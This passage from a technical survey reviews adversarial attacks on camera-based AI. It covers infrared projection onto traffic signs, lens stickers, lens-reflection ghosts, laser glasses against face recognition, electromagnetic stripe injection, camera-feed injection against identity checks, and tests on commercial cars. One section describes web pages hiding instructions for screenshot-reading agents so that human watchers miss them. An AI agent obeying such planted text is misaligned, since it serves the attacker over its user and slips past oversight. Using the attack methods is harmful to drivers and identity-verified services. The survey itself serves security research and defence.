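Many camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used this light to change how a traffic sign looks to a camera without touching the sign. They shone an infrared lamp at the sign through a transparent film printed with small squares. The squares block the infrared, so the parts of the sign they shade keep their normal colours while the rest looks brighter and redder.

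The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. According to Zimmer and colleagues, carmakers often leave this filter out because it adds cost and makes it harder for the camera to work in the dark.

The researchers modelled the lamp's effect on each colour channel c as

recorded value = v_c + ρ_c · v_red

where v is the value without the lamp. The factor ρ_c is largest for the red channel and shrinks as daylight increases. In simulations with German speed-limit signs, the attack made a classifier read other limits as the lowest one in 92% of attempts at 2,000 lux, but in only 41% at 4,000 lux. Lux measures how much light falls on a surface.

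The attacker chooses only which squares to print. The physical tests used a 16 by 16 grid, which gives 256 yes-or-no choices. Because these choices have no gradient, the attack starts with a random set of squares, replaces some of them, and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move in the direction the attacker wants. It replaces fewer squares as the search continues. To make the pattern robust, the attack averages over changes in viewpoint, distance, brightness, alignment and motion blur.

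The researchers placed the lamp 2 m from a sign lit by about 1,000 lux and aligned it by hand using a live camera picture. For each of four kinds of misclassification, they tested ten patterns with a camera about 4 m away. All the patterns worked indoors, and eight to ten of each set worked outdoors. The researchers then drove towards the sign from 30 m away. Patterns that disguised a stop sign as a speed limit succeeded in 96.3% of video frames at 10 km/h and 84.5% at 30 km/h. The same wrong label persisted across most frames, so a majority vote would not have corrected it, although it would have corrected the errors caused by the early printed stop signs. But all the classifiers were research models rather than production car software.

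An infrared filter would stop the attack, but the camera would lose night vision. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering signs with infrared-absorbing film, but the film made the signs harder to recognise in ordinary light. In digital tests, smoothing the image or training on adversarial examples reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%.

The researchers' own defence counts the separate shapes in the picture of the sign, since the projected squares add many edges. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% in static tests and 25% in video from the moving car, where distant signs were too small to divide into shapes reliably. These figures may be optimistic because they chose the detection thresholds using the same images they tested on. An attacker could also try to evade the defence by using fewer, larger squares.

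### Stickers on the lens

A camera focused on a distant object cannot also focus on a dot stuck to its lens. The dot appears as a large, translucent blur, and printing it smaller makes the blur fainter but not smaller. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, modelled each dot as a blend of the original pixel value x and the dot's colour γ:

recorded value = (1 − α) · x + α · γ, with α = α_max · exp(−(s²/r²)^β)

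Here s is the distance from the dot's centre, r is its effective radius, α_max is its maximum opacity, and β controls how sharply it fades. For example, suppose α_max is 0.3, β is 1, and a red dot covers pixels with a red value of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The red value becomes 0.65 at the centre of the dot, about 0.56 at a distance of one radius, and almost exactly 0.5 at two radii. No values of these parameters can produce the fine patterns that ordinary gradient attacks use.

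The researchers photographed 50 printed dots to estimate the radius, opacity and fading, then kept these fixed. They then had to choose only each dot's position and one of ten colours. For one dot at a time, they tested every colour at each point of a 45 by 45 grid (20,250 combinations) and kept the best. They then used gradients to fine-tune the positions.

A sticker on the lens affects every frame in the same way, so one pattern must work on many pictures of the target object. Li and colleagues optimised their patterns over about 1,000 photographs of each kind of object, using the classifier's weights. They filmed through stickers with six dots, recording a keyboard, a street sign and a mug from various angles and distances. Across five videos, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 53% of frames and the correct one in 27%. One sticker made it label a street sign as a guitar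 pick in 605 of 1,000 frames.

The often-quoted success rate of 49.6% comes from a digital test with ten dots. Restricting the attack to printable, inconspicuous dots weakened it considerably. An unrestricted digital pattern made the classifier label street signs as projectors 83% of the time, but it was too opaque and brightly coloured to print as a faint sticker.

Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, extended the idea to detectors and tried to hide stop signs while leaving other objects detectable. They optimised the position, size, slant and colour of eight blurred ovals, a total of 64 numbers. Their loss function combined the detector's confidence in the stop sign, the accuracy of the box around it, the change in confidence for other objects, and how far the colours were from printable ones.

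Zolfi and colleagues put the printed patch on a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen. The YOLOv5 detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs it had found without the patch. With randomly placed ovals it missed 20.57%, so the optimisation accounts for about half of the effect. With the patch, the detector also missed 21.54% of other objects, little more than the 19.27% it missed with random ovals. In most scenes the detector eventually found the stop sign, but so late that a car would have had little time to react. They suggest anomaly detection and active checks of the sensor as countermeasures, but did not test them.

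### A display that changes with the scene

In *Why Don't You Clean Your Glasses?*, Han, Chan and colleagues (2023) replaced a fixed sticker with EvilEye, a small transparent display in front of the lens that can change its pattern when the camera turns from a stop sign to a speed limit sign. A second sensor, such as another camera or a GPS receiver with a map of signs, determines which pattern it shows. The attacker can also leave the display blank until a target appears, which makes the attack harder to notice.

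Patterns on the display blur, as they do on a sticker, and the screen and camera also distort their colours. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict these effects from 10,000 pairs of displayed patterns and photographs. They could then compute gradients through this network and the target model. Each pattern had 100 dots of fixed size, each with two coordinates and three colour values, so the attacker optimised 500 numbers.

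The researchers tested EvilEye on model signs 3 cm wide, up to 47 cm from the camera, which is equivalent to a full-size sign about 12 m away. Outdoors, a classifier kept making errors at every light level they tested. The attack almost always hid stop signs from two detectors at up to 600 lux and still worked to some extent at 3,000 lux, which the researchers compare to noon on an overcast day. Adding a dark filter that blocked about 90% of incoming light extended the attack to 60,000 lux. The filter also darkens the sign, which may have made it harder to recognise.

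Existing defences gave uneven protection against EvilEye. Randomly resizing and padding the image made little difference. Training the classifier on images partly covered by adversarial patches lowered the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 26.1% at 1,500 lux, but the rate stayed at 100% at 300 lux and below. Each EvilEye pattern works on only one camera, so changing the hardware or camera settings could also weaken the attack.

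### Reflections inside the lens

Bright light from the side can bounce between the glass elements of a lens and create pale shapes called ghosts elsewhere in the picture. Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) found in *GhostImage* that a projector aimed at a camera can put a coloured pattern inside such a ghost. The projector has to be off to one side, because directly in front of the camera it would block the view of the object.

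The attacker has to place the ghost over the object without seeing the camera's picture. Man and colleagues found that the light source, the centre of the image and the ghost lie on a straight line. If O is the centre, A is the position of the light source in the image and r is a constant for each ghost, the ghost appears at

G = O − (A − O)/r

For example, if r is 2 and the light source is 400 pixels to the right of the centre, the ghost is 200 pixels to the left. The light source can be outside the picture.

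The ghost shows only a small part of the projected image, and that part contains fewer projector pixels as the distance grows. Man and colleagues used patterns of 32 by 32 blocks at 1 m, 8 by 8 at 3 m and 2 by 2 at 5 m, the last of which has only 12 colour values. By their formula, the width in blocks should be inversely proportional to distance, which would allow about 6 by 6 at 5 m, so these tests may understate what is possible at longer range.

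A camera's automatic exposure also reacts to the projector. The researchers modelled the recorded colour as

y = g · (x + ρ · I · H · p), with g = I₀ / (I₀ + I)

Here x is the object's colour, p is the projected colour scaled to unit length, I is the projector's light at the camera, and I₀ is the ambient light. H is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how the projector and camera distort colours, and ρ is a constant. If the projector's light equals the ambient light, g is ½ and the object appears half as bright. A projector can only add light, but the camera's exposure control lets the attacker darken the object too.

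An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can project a shrunken picture of the sign they want it to report. This made the classifier report a sign that wasn't there in 41% of laboratory attempts at 1 m and 10% at 5 m. Making it report a real sign as a different one worked in 33% of attempts at 1 m and none at 5 m. Results improved considerably when the attacker had the weights and optimised the colour of each block through the exposure model, with a penalty for negative values because the projector cannot remove light.

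Outdoors, Man and colleagues put a camera on the bonnet of a car near a junction and the projector on the kerb about 4 m away. The optimised patterns produced the chosen label in 51% of attempts at dusk and 42.9% at night, but never at noon. They estimate that the projector's light at the camera must be about 4/3 of the ambient light for the attack to succeed reliably. They measured 40,000 lux of ambient light at noon, so the projector would have had to deliver about 53,000 lux.

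A lens hood would block much of the stray light but also narrow the camera's view. Software could look for suspicious ghosts, but they are transparent, and natural ones are common enough to cause false alarms.

### A laser aimed at a face-recognition camera

*The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Agile, an attack on face recognition systems. The attacker wears glasses fitted with a small infrared laser and aims it at the camera lens from 20 to 60 cm away, which adds a bright spot and rings to the picture of the face. The main setting the attacker can adjust is the laser's strength. A moderate beam can make the system mistake the wearer for someone else or fail to recognise them, while a strong one prevents it from finding a face at all.

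Five people each tried 190 strengths to stop the FaceNet model from recognising them, and on average only 18 worked. Impersonating a particular person was much harder, because an attacker can adjust only the strength. Fifteen attackers tried every strength against each of five randomly chosen targets, or 2,850 combinations per target. At most 22 combinations (0.77%) worked for any one target, and for two targets none did.

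Wang and colleagues therefore also searched for which attacker and target to pair. They simulated the laser's pattern on photographs, identified the pairs and laser strengths most likely to confuse the model, and tested those with the real laser. They give an example success rate of 80% within 8 seconds. To plan this way, an attacker must know the model and the faces in its database.

Many face-recognition systems keep taking pictures until they find a match, so an impersonator needs only one success. But if a gate admits everyone except people on a blocklist, someone on that list has to avoid recognition in every frame, which makes it risky to try many laser strengths at the gate.

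### Stripes from line-by-line readout

Because many sensors read out line by line, a light that flickers quickly brightens some rows and not others, even if people see it as steady. If each row starts T milliseconds after the last and collects light for e milliseconds, a flash lasting p milliseconds affects about

(p + e)/T rows

With T at 0.03 milliseconds, a 3-millisecond flash affects about 133 rows if the exposure lasts 1 millisecond and about 433 if it lasts 10. Stripes are therefore sharper in bright scenes, where exposures are short, but the stronger ambient light also makes them fainter. If the light covers the sensor evenly, the attacker can choose the timing, length, brightness and colour of the flashes but can't vary the pattern along a row.

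Han and colleagues describe work by Köhler and others that used bright, modulated light to disrupt images. Wang and colleagues mention another attack, Rolling Colors, which used a visible laser to make vehicle cameras misread the colour of traffic lights.

### Electromagnetic interference between sensor and processor

Radio-frequency interference can corrupt the raw image on its way from the sensor to the image signal processor (ISP). *GlitchHiker* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) explains why this often produces purple stripes. On the Raspberry Pi computer studied in the paper, the receiver discards any row with serious transmission errors and writes the next good row in its place.

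Rows of a Bayer sensor alternate between blue–green and green–red. If the receiver discards one row, all the rows below move up by one, and the processor treats their green values as red or blue and their red and blue values as green. Green values are usually the highest, so the picture below the missing row turns purple. Losing a second row restores the correct order below it, which leaves a purple stripe between the two missing rows. Grey areas look the same because their three colour values are equal.

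The attacker can control where a stripe starts, how wide it is and how many there are. Jiang and colleagues timed the interference by detecting the camera's faint emissions, which reveal when each frame begins. They produced stripes on all eight cameras they tested, which included dashboard cameras, a home security camera, an access-control unit and a phone. The maximum attack distance ranged from 15 to 82 mm, depending on the camera. A directional antenna extended it to more than 30 cm in a test with one camera.

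The researchers showed 100 street scenes on a monitor to three of the cameras and added one stripe to each picture. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed, invented or mislabelled at least one object. Success rates ranged from 82.7% against YOLOv3 to 98.5% against Faster R-CNN. This definition is generous for street scenes with many objects, because an error on any one of them counts. Against two face detectors, the rates were 80.4% and 76.3%.

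For targeted attacks, Jiang and colleagues simulated the missing rows and searched for the best stripe settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next trial. In their examples, a truck disappeared and a traffic light became a stop sign, but only under ideal conditions. Changes in exposure altered the colours enough to make some attempts fail, and a real attacker would not have access to the camera's images.

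Shielding the connection is the most direct countermeasure. Better error handling in the receiver would also help, for example by leaving a gap for each discarded row so that the colours below it stay in order. Jiang and colleagues also propose software that detects the stripes from colour differences between images.

### Distance, light and aim outside the laboratory

| Attack | Where the equipment has to be | Conditions tested |
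|---|---|---|
| Infrared on signs | About 2 m from the sign | Static camera 4–9 m away, or a car approaching from 30 m; about 1,000 lux |
| Camera stickers | On the lens | Video of real objects |
| Translucent patch | On the lens | Driving videos on a screen |
| EvilEye | Directly in front of the lens | Model signs; up to 3,000 lux, or 60,000 with a dark filter |
| GhostImage | 1–5 m from the camera, aimed at its lens | Stationary camera; failed outdoors at 40,000 lux |
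| Agile | 20–60 cm from the camera, aimed at its lens | People facing a camera in a laboratory |
| GlitchHiker | 15–82 mm from the camera, or over 30 cm with a directional antenna | Mostly pictures on a monitor |

The infrared attack on signs is the easiest to imagine on a public road because the attacker can align a small device once, leave it by the roadside and affect every suitable camera that passes. Daylight is the main obstacle. The sign received about 1,000 lux in the tests, but Man and colleagues measured 4,000 lux at dusk, so the attack is most plausible in deep shade or after sunset.

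GhostImage would be much harder to use against moving cars. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 m in 0.36 seconds, and the attacker would have to keep a ghost over the sign for enough of that time to affect the car's decision. A fixed security camera is a more realistic target. The laser glasses benefit from similar conditions, because the attacker can stand still at a known distance while the system waits for a match.

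A sticker on the lens needs no aiming and works in daylight, because it moves with the camera and tints the light passing through it. But someone has to touch the lens to apply it, perhaps during a repair or before the camera reaches its owner. GlitchHiker requires almost the same access. Jiang and colleagues attached a small device to the back of a dashboard camera in a car and caused all three kinds of detection error, but an ordinary dashboard camera only records video and doesn't steer the car.

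A person who can touch a camera could also cover it or replace its feed. Covering it may trigger an obstruction warning, so a faint pattern mainly helps an attacker who wants the camera to seem to work normally. Even that attacker may not need to optimise the pattern. Zolfi and colleagues put plain coloured films over the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A cyan film made the car's display show a red traffic light as green, and a red film stopped the car from detecting a stop sign. In their screen tests, however, plain films also hid more than 80% of other objects, which a driver or monitoring program would be much more likely to notice.

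## Supplying the digital image: uploads, substituted cameras and intercepted feeds

Attackers who supply the digital image can choose its pixel values directly, as most research on adversarial examples assumes, without having to get a pattern through a lens and sensor. The service still processes those pixels before the model receives them.

### How close each attacker gets to the model input

An uploader can almost directly control the model's input, because they choose the file's format, dimensions and pixel values. If a service shrinks each picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels and then crops out the central 224 by 224, an attacker can upload a lossless 256 by 256 picture, which the resizing leaves unchanged. Apart from normalisation, the model then receives the centre of the picture just as the attacker made it. The uploader has less control if the service recompresses files, rejects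 small pictures or uses settings they do not know. They also need the model's weights, a surrogate model or many queries to work out which pixel values to use.

The owner of a phone controls the device, so they can replace the camera's output with a file or another video source. An app that checks faces may compress the video before sending it, and software then finds the face and crops the picture around it. The attacker may learn only whether the check succeeded.

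An attacker who intercepts a live feed, for example with a device on the camera's cable, can set every pixel, whereas radio interference with the same cable only corrupts the picture crudely. But the attacker has to alter each frame before the next one arrives, and the receiving computer still resizes the altered frame.

The author of a web page supplies pictures and text to any software agent that reads the page as a screenshot. The agent's computer draws the page, so its window size, zoom and fonts affect where everything appears. An advertiser controls even less, since a 300-by-250-pixel advertisement covers 3.6% of a 1,920-by-1,080 screen. If the agent shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 720, the advertisement becomes about 200 by 167 pixels, or 250 by 208 if the browser's zoom is at 125%. Code on the page can usually read the window size and adapt the picture, but it cannot detect how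 the agent will resize the screenshot.

*Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack that comes closest to changing the model's input directly. It adds a perturbation inside the chip that runs the model, after any software that inspects incoming images has run. The attack requires malware or a hidden alteration to the hardware, and the researchers demonstrated it on a simulated chip.

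### When a small perturbation is worth the effort

An attacker who fully controls an image often has no need for a small perturbation because, as Evtimov and colleagues noted, they can send a different picture. An intruder who controls a security camera's feed can play back footage of an empty corridor. A fraudster can submit a video of someone else's face instead of computing a perturbation that makes their own face match that person's. Making the model more robust to perturbations would not stop either attack.

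Research papers sometimes overlook an attacker's ability to replace the whole image. *Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) proposes small add-on modules that harden traffic-sign classifiers. It assumes that the attacker can insert data into the digital pipeline, but defines the permitted changes by how similar the altered image looks to the original. It tests standard gradient attacks and an adversarial patch. The modules raised accuracy under attack by up to 24.09%, but an attacker with that access could replace a frame with one that contains no sign.

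A perturbation is useful when a person or another check also sees the image. A guard may notice that a colleague has vanished from the corridor on the monitor but miss a change of a few grey levels. Someone watching an agent browse the web might notice a strange instruction on the page, so an attacker has reason to use text that becomes readable only when the agent shrinks the screenshot. If nobody is watching, the attacker can write the instruction in plain view.

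Perturbations also help an attacker when the image has to keep its content, as with the pirated boxing match. Replacing whole frames of a car's video is risky because the video has to stay consistent with the car's movement and its other sensors.

Even attackers who supply the digital image may not need to keep every pixel within a few grey levels of the original. A morphed passport photograph, for example, blends two people's faces so that both can use the passport. It can differ greatly from a photograph of either person and still satisfy an official who compares it with the applicant.

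### Presentation and injection attacks on face verification

Many banks and public services let people prove their identity from home. The applicant photographs an identity document and takes a selfie or a short video. Software compares the two faces, and a liveness test checks that a real person is in front of the camera. Some tests require the person to blink, nod or turn their head.

The standard diagram of a biometric system runs from data capture through signal processing and comparison to a decision, with a database of reference faces alongside. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of an international standard, uses a version that marks nine points of attack. Type 1 is a presentation attack, in which someone shows a false object, such as a mask or a screen, to a genuine camera. Type 2 is an injection attack (unrelated to prompt injection),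 in which someone replaces the captured data before the system extracts features from the face. An injected picture therefore still passes through the system's face detection, cropping and resizing. The other seven points cover tampering with later processing, the stored references, the score or the decision.

Which attack is practical depends largely on who controls the camera. In Wenzhou, China, local government employees held up printed masks of absent colleagues to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). The employees could stand in front of the attendance machine but presumably could not alter its software. A customer who opens a bank account on their own phone can alter almost everything that happens before the data leaves the phone.

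If an attacker shows a fake video x′ on a screen, the model receives t(c(x′)), where c is capture and t is preprocessing. If they inject the same video, the model receives t(x′). An injected video therefore lacks the traces of capture that many liveness tests look for, such as the glare, visible pixel grid or paper edge that can appear when a camera films a screen or a printed page.

In the presentation *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), editor of the European specification on injection attacks, says attackers have an incentive to use injection because the best liveness tests easily detect screens. According to Carta, injection loses little or no image quality and leaves only the face to examine. Carta separates the delivery method from the material delivered. The method may be a false camera or the replacement of a real camera's images in transit. The material may be a stolen recording, an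 altered one such as a face swap, or an entirely synthetic face.

Asking a user to nod or blink stops an attacker who has only a still photograph, but may not stop one who has animated it. In April 2021, police in Hefei broke up a group that turned photographs into videos of people nodding, blinking, frowning and opening their mouths. The Xinhua investigation *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022) reports that the group sold the videos for 2 to 10 yuan each to people who registered phone cards in other people's names.

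### The Shanghai invoices and a vendor's exercise

The best-known criminal case began in 2018 and concerned tax invoices in Shanghai. Yuan (2021) reported in the *Xinmin Evening News* that the defendants bought high-definition portraits and identity-card details and used them to make videos of the victims nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. After "special technical processing", these videos passed a government platform's face check, which allowed others to issue false invoices. The defendants also helped customers get past checks in payment, security and shopping apps. According to Shine's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, a court sentenced two people to jail and fined them up to 70,000 yuan.

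MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, includes the case. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of ATLAS data, labels it an incident, meaning it happened outside a test. Another copy, AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), reports that the two individuals "were able to fraudulently collect $77 million". Prosecutors said the false invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan, and South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* converted that total to $76.2 million. The $77 million figure probably overstates what the criminals gained, because an invoice's face value is not their profit.

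AVID also files the case under adversarial examples. That fits the broad definition, since the attackers designed the videos to make the system err, but none of these accounts mentions gradients or small perturbations. The evidence that the attackers replaced the camera's feed comes mainly from the ATLAS record, which credits a security team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Yuan's phrase about technical processing is consistent with this but does not prove it.

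In December 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a case based on a test by iProov, a company that sells face verification. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, describes how iProov's red team simulated an attack by combining a live face swap with an app that replaced a phone's camera feed. ("KYC", or "know your customer", refers to financial companies' identity checks.) In a simulated application to a financial service, the system accepted the false identity, and the liveness test did not flag the session. The phone had not been modified to give the user extra privileges, so basic checks for such changes were less likely to detect the attack.

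PromptRiskDB labels this case an exercise. It had no victim, and Mitchell gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate. iProov (2025), which benefits commercially from concern about such attacks, announced that the case "confirms a critical, high-risk vulnerability" that exposes users worldwide. One success in a test environment shows that the attack is possible, but not how many services it would defeat.

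The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), a wider review, found that such tools were often unreliable. It covered 17 face-swapping tools and eight camera-injection tools discussed on criminal forums and social media. Only five of the face-swapping tools offered genuine real-time swaps, and three of those could feed a virtual camera, software that a computer treats as a camera. Most injection tools reacted too slowly to randomised prompts. They sometimes got past checks in a web browser but generally failed against modern verification software built into apps.

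The reviewers took the face-swapping results from the tools' own documentation and did not test the injection tools against every commercial product. They collected the tools between July 2024 and April 2025, so newer tools may respond faster.

### Flaws in the software around the model

Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong examined 18 software kits that developers build into phone apps to check faces, and found security flaws in 11 of them. An attacker could exploit these flaws with only still photographs of the victim, without a convincing video (CUHK, 2023). The team then scanned more than 18,000 apps and found that about 300 contained at least one vulnerable kit. The scan only checked whether the kits were present, so it does not show that all of those apps were exploitable.

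In *The Living Dead*, the conference slides for their study, Wang, Luo and Lau (2023) assume that attackers fully control their own phones. Many apps nevertheless ran part of the liveness test on the phone and trusted the result. In some kits, the phone could change the movements the test required or the score needed to pass. In others, nothing tied the test result to the picture that the service later compared with the victim's identity document, so an attacker could pass the test with one picture and then substitute another.

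Some services ran a second liveness test on their servers to detect photographs of printed pictures. This test failed because the attacker had the victim's original image file, which showed no signs of having been rephotographed. Other services used motion-sensor data to detect emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer, but this did not stop an attacker who used a real phone.

Wang and colleagues recognise that developers accept these risks to send less data. A liveness test on the phone sends one to three pictures to the server, while a test on the server may need a hundred or more video frames, which are slow to send over a poor connection. The researchers recommend running the test on the server where possible and never trusting results from the phone. This prevents the user from changing the test or its result, but it does not by itself show whether the video came from a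 camera.

### How often injection attacks happen

Most published figures on how often these attacks occur come from companies with a commercial interest in the problem. The World Economic Forum repeats figures from two vendors, iProov, which reported a 783% increase in injection attacks in 2024, and Jumio, which reported an 88% annual rise in 2025. Carta also cites a 200% increase in 2023 from the research firm Gartner. None of these percentages comes with a starting number, so an increase of 783% could be from 100 attacks to 883 or from 100,000 to 883,000. A company may also detect more attacks because it has gained customers or improved its detector. A forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028 comes from a market report that the trade publication Biometric Update produced with a consultancy.

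Public bodies have provided better evidence that these attacks are feasible than of how common they are. The ISO/IEC draft cites security agencies and standards bodies in France, Germany, Spain and the European Union on the attacks' feasibility. Yuan gives official counts from Shanghai's Hongkou district, where prosecutors received 50 cases involving 104 people from 2019 onwards. But these counts include every kind of offence against personal information, such as selling data, so they cannot be used to work out how many cases involved a false camera feed.

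### What CEN/TS 18099 tests

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for testing defences against injection attacks. A laboratory first looks for an attack that gets through, then tries to reproduce it. It rates each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge it requires, and by the access the attacker needs to the system and to the victim's biometric data. The laboratory also checks that the system accepts legitimate users.

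The specification has basic, substantial and high levels of difficulty. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post sponsored by a test laboratory, gives virtual cameras and emulators as examples of substantial attacks. High-level tests include changes to the phone's operating system. A pass means that the laboratory found no successful, repeatable attack up to the chosen level but, as Carta acknowledges, does not guarantee that none exists.

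According to iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the specification excludes presentation attacks, which the ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover, and all other points of attack on the diagram. It also excludes evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure hardware. A service that wants evidence about masks and signed images as well as injected videos therefore needs additional tests.

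CEN initially limited the specification to three years. In late 2026, after two years, it is due to ask its members whether to turn the specification into a full European Standard. The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development in July 2026, and its publication is planned for 2027, according to iBeta's post. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, already requires injection testing.

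### Device checks, signed capture and injection detection

Device integrity checks look for signs that a user has altered the phone or that another program is intercepting the app's calls to the camera. They can catch many existing injection tools, because half of those in the World Economic Forum's review needed special privileges on the phone, which usually leave detectable traces. But the attacker owns the phone and can try to hide those traces. iProov's exercise also succeeded on a phone without special privileges.

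Signed capture has a stronger basis. A secure component in the camera computes a cryptographic signature from the image and a secret key, and the server rejects any image whose signature does not match. Changing a single pixel invalidates the signature, so the camera has to either resize and compress the image before signing it or send the server the original.

The main obstacle to signing images in the camera is that ordinary cameras lack the necessary hardware. *安全摄像头的探索与实践* (Zhang, 2024) describes a Chinese industry alliance's work on secure cameras to counter injected deepfakes. According to Biometric Update, experts at the European Association for Biometrics think signing in the camera's firmware is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A signature also proves only that a particular camera took the picture. If an attacker plays a fake video on a screen and films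 it, the camera will sign the recording, so the service still needs to test for presentation attacks.

Injection detection looks for evidence of a false source and needs no special hardware. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) at the identity-verification company Verigram describe a detector they built that ignores the picture. It sends the camera requests to change its resolution and frame rate, compares the requested settings with those the browser reports and those the camera actually delivers, and measures how long each change takes. Physical hardware often needs time to adjust. In one pair of sessions, the real camera took at least 50 times as long as the virtual one for four of six changes, but about the same time for the other two.

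The researchers trained and tested the detector on 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks. The table applies the detector's error rates to a hypothetical service with 10,000 genuine users and 1,000 attackers using virtual cameras.

| Share of virtual cameras that get through | Attackers stopped | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1,460 |
| 1% | 990 | 6,830 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 9,170 |

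The paper describes the false-alarm rate as low, but even the most lenient setting rejects about one genuine user in seven. The detector is therefore usable only to trigger further checks, and the researchers recommend combining it with other defences. They also report that more training data improved the results.

Some of the detector's accuracy may come from recognising how cameras behave on each operating system, because attacks made up 96% of the Linux sessions but only 4% of the Android ones. The detector also covers only virtual cameras, so an attacker who overwrites a real camera's images later in the process would evade it.

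Randomised prompts and flashes of coloured light from the screen can expose a face swap that responds too slowly or has the wrong lighting. These checks will become less useful as face-swapping software gets faster.

### One perturbation for every frame of a live feed

Fraudsters can prepare much of their material before a face check, but someone who alters a live feed has to keep up with the camera. At 30 frames per second, the attacker has 33 milliseconds to receive each frame, change it and pass it on. If they use gradients to compute the change for each frame, even a single step requires running the model forwards and backwards within that time.

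Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, measured how fast an attacker could compute a new perturbation for each frame. Because successive frames are similar, they proposed updating the previous frame's perturbation by only one step. On a desktop graphics card they reached 12.44 frames per second, which was fast enough for driving data recorded at 10 frames per second but would be too slow for an ordinary video camera. A small device hidden on a cable has far less computing power than a desktop graphics card.

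The attacker can instead do the calculation in advance and find one perturbation, δ, that works on many frames. Given sample frames x₁ to xₙ, they maximise

Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ)), with no value of δ larger than ε

where L measures progress towards the attacker's goal. This is a universal perturbation. During the attack, the device only has to add the stored values to each frame. *TOG* (2020), an earlier study of attacks on object detectors, described the cost of this live step as almost zero.

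A change that hides one stop sign may not hide another. In the four-pixel classifier from earlier, the change of 0.05 per pixel that hid a stop sign with a score of 0.2 lowers the score of any picture by 0.35. A stop sign that scores 0.5 therefore falls only to 0.15, and the classifier still recognises it. In a deep network the gradient also differs between pictures, so a universal perturbation is a compromise between them.

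Wu and colleagues built a small device that sits between a USB camera and a computer and presents itself to the computer as the camera. The attacker can then control the pixels without breaking into the operating system, but still needs the detector's weights to compute the perturbation. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the attack as white-box and digital, which doesn't show that the attacker also needs physical access to the cable.

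Wu and colleagues tried to make the YOLO detector report objects that were not there. They computed the perturbation by taking gradient steps on one frame after another of a 30-second video from one map in a driving simulator, and reduced the step size after each pass so that later steps would not undo earlier ones. They limited the perturbation to 8 grey levels and tested it on that map and six others.

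| | Map used to compute the perturbation | Six other maps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of objects reported | 346 | 25–100 |
| Detections unchanged by the attack | 0.08% | 0.3–11% |
| Detections unchanged by the older TOG attack | 43% | 65–97% |

The perturbation was weaker on unfamiliar maps but still changed most detections there, despite differences in weather, time of day and surroundings. But all seven maps came from the same simulator, so the results do not show how well a perturbation computed on one real street would work on another. Other software could also easily notice hundreds of false objects. Wu and colleagues' method can instead hide objects if the attacker minimises the loss, but this test measured only false detections.

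If the camera signed or otherwise authenticated each frame, the computer could reject images from a device on the cable. This would not help if the camera itself added the perturbation, because the altered frames would carry valid signatures. Wu and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could build such a camera.

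## From a wrong prediction to a failed system

Most attack success rates measure how often a model's output is wrong. The attacker usually wants the whole system to fail, for example by making a car drive past a stop sign. Whether that happens also depends on the software between the model and the brakes, which may combine several frames, keep track of earlier detections, compare the camera with other sensors, or apply fixed rules before it acts.

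For example, suppose the software accepts a label only if at least three of five frames agree, and an attack makes each frame wrong independently. If each frame is wrong 30% of the time, the attack succeeds 16% of the time. If each is wrong 70% of the time, it succeeds 84% of the time. Voting reduces the attack's success rate when each frame is wrong less than half the time, but increases it when frames are wrong more often than that.

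*Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey by Li and colleagues, states that perception errors "propagate and amplify throughout the system". Tests on complete systems show that this happens in some, but in others most errors have no effect.

### Sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks could hide road signs from cars on the market. They borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular US brands, which they did not name. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both, which made five pairs of car and sign.

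The researchers chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred to unfamiliar detectors in physical tests. They had to rebuild all three because nobody had released the code. They computed each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations.

The researchers tested each combination three times on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards the sign at 5 mph from about 50 m away. An attack succeeded if the car did not display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it, because that is when the driver needed the information. Without an attack, the cars displayed the sign every time.

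| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
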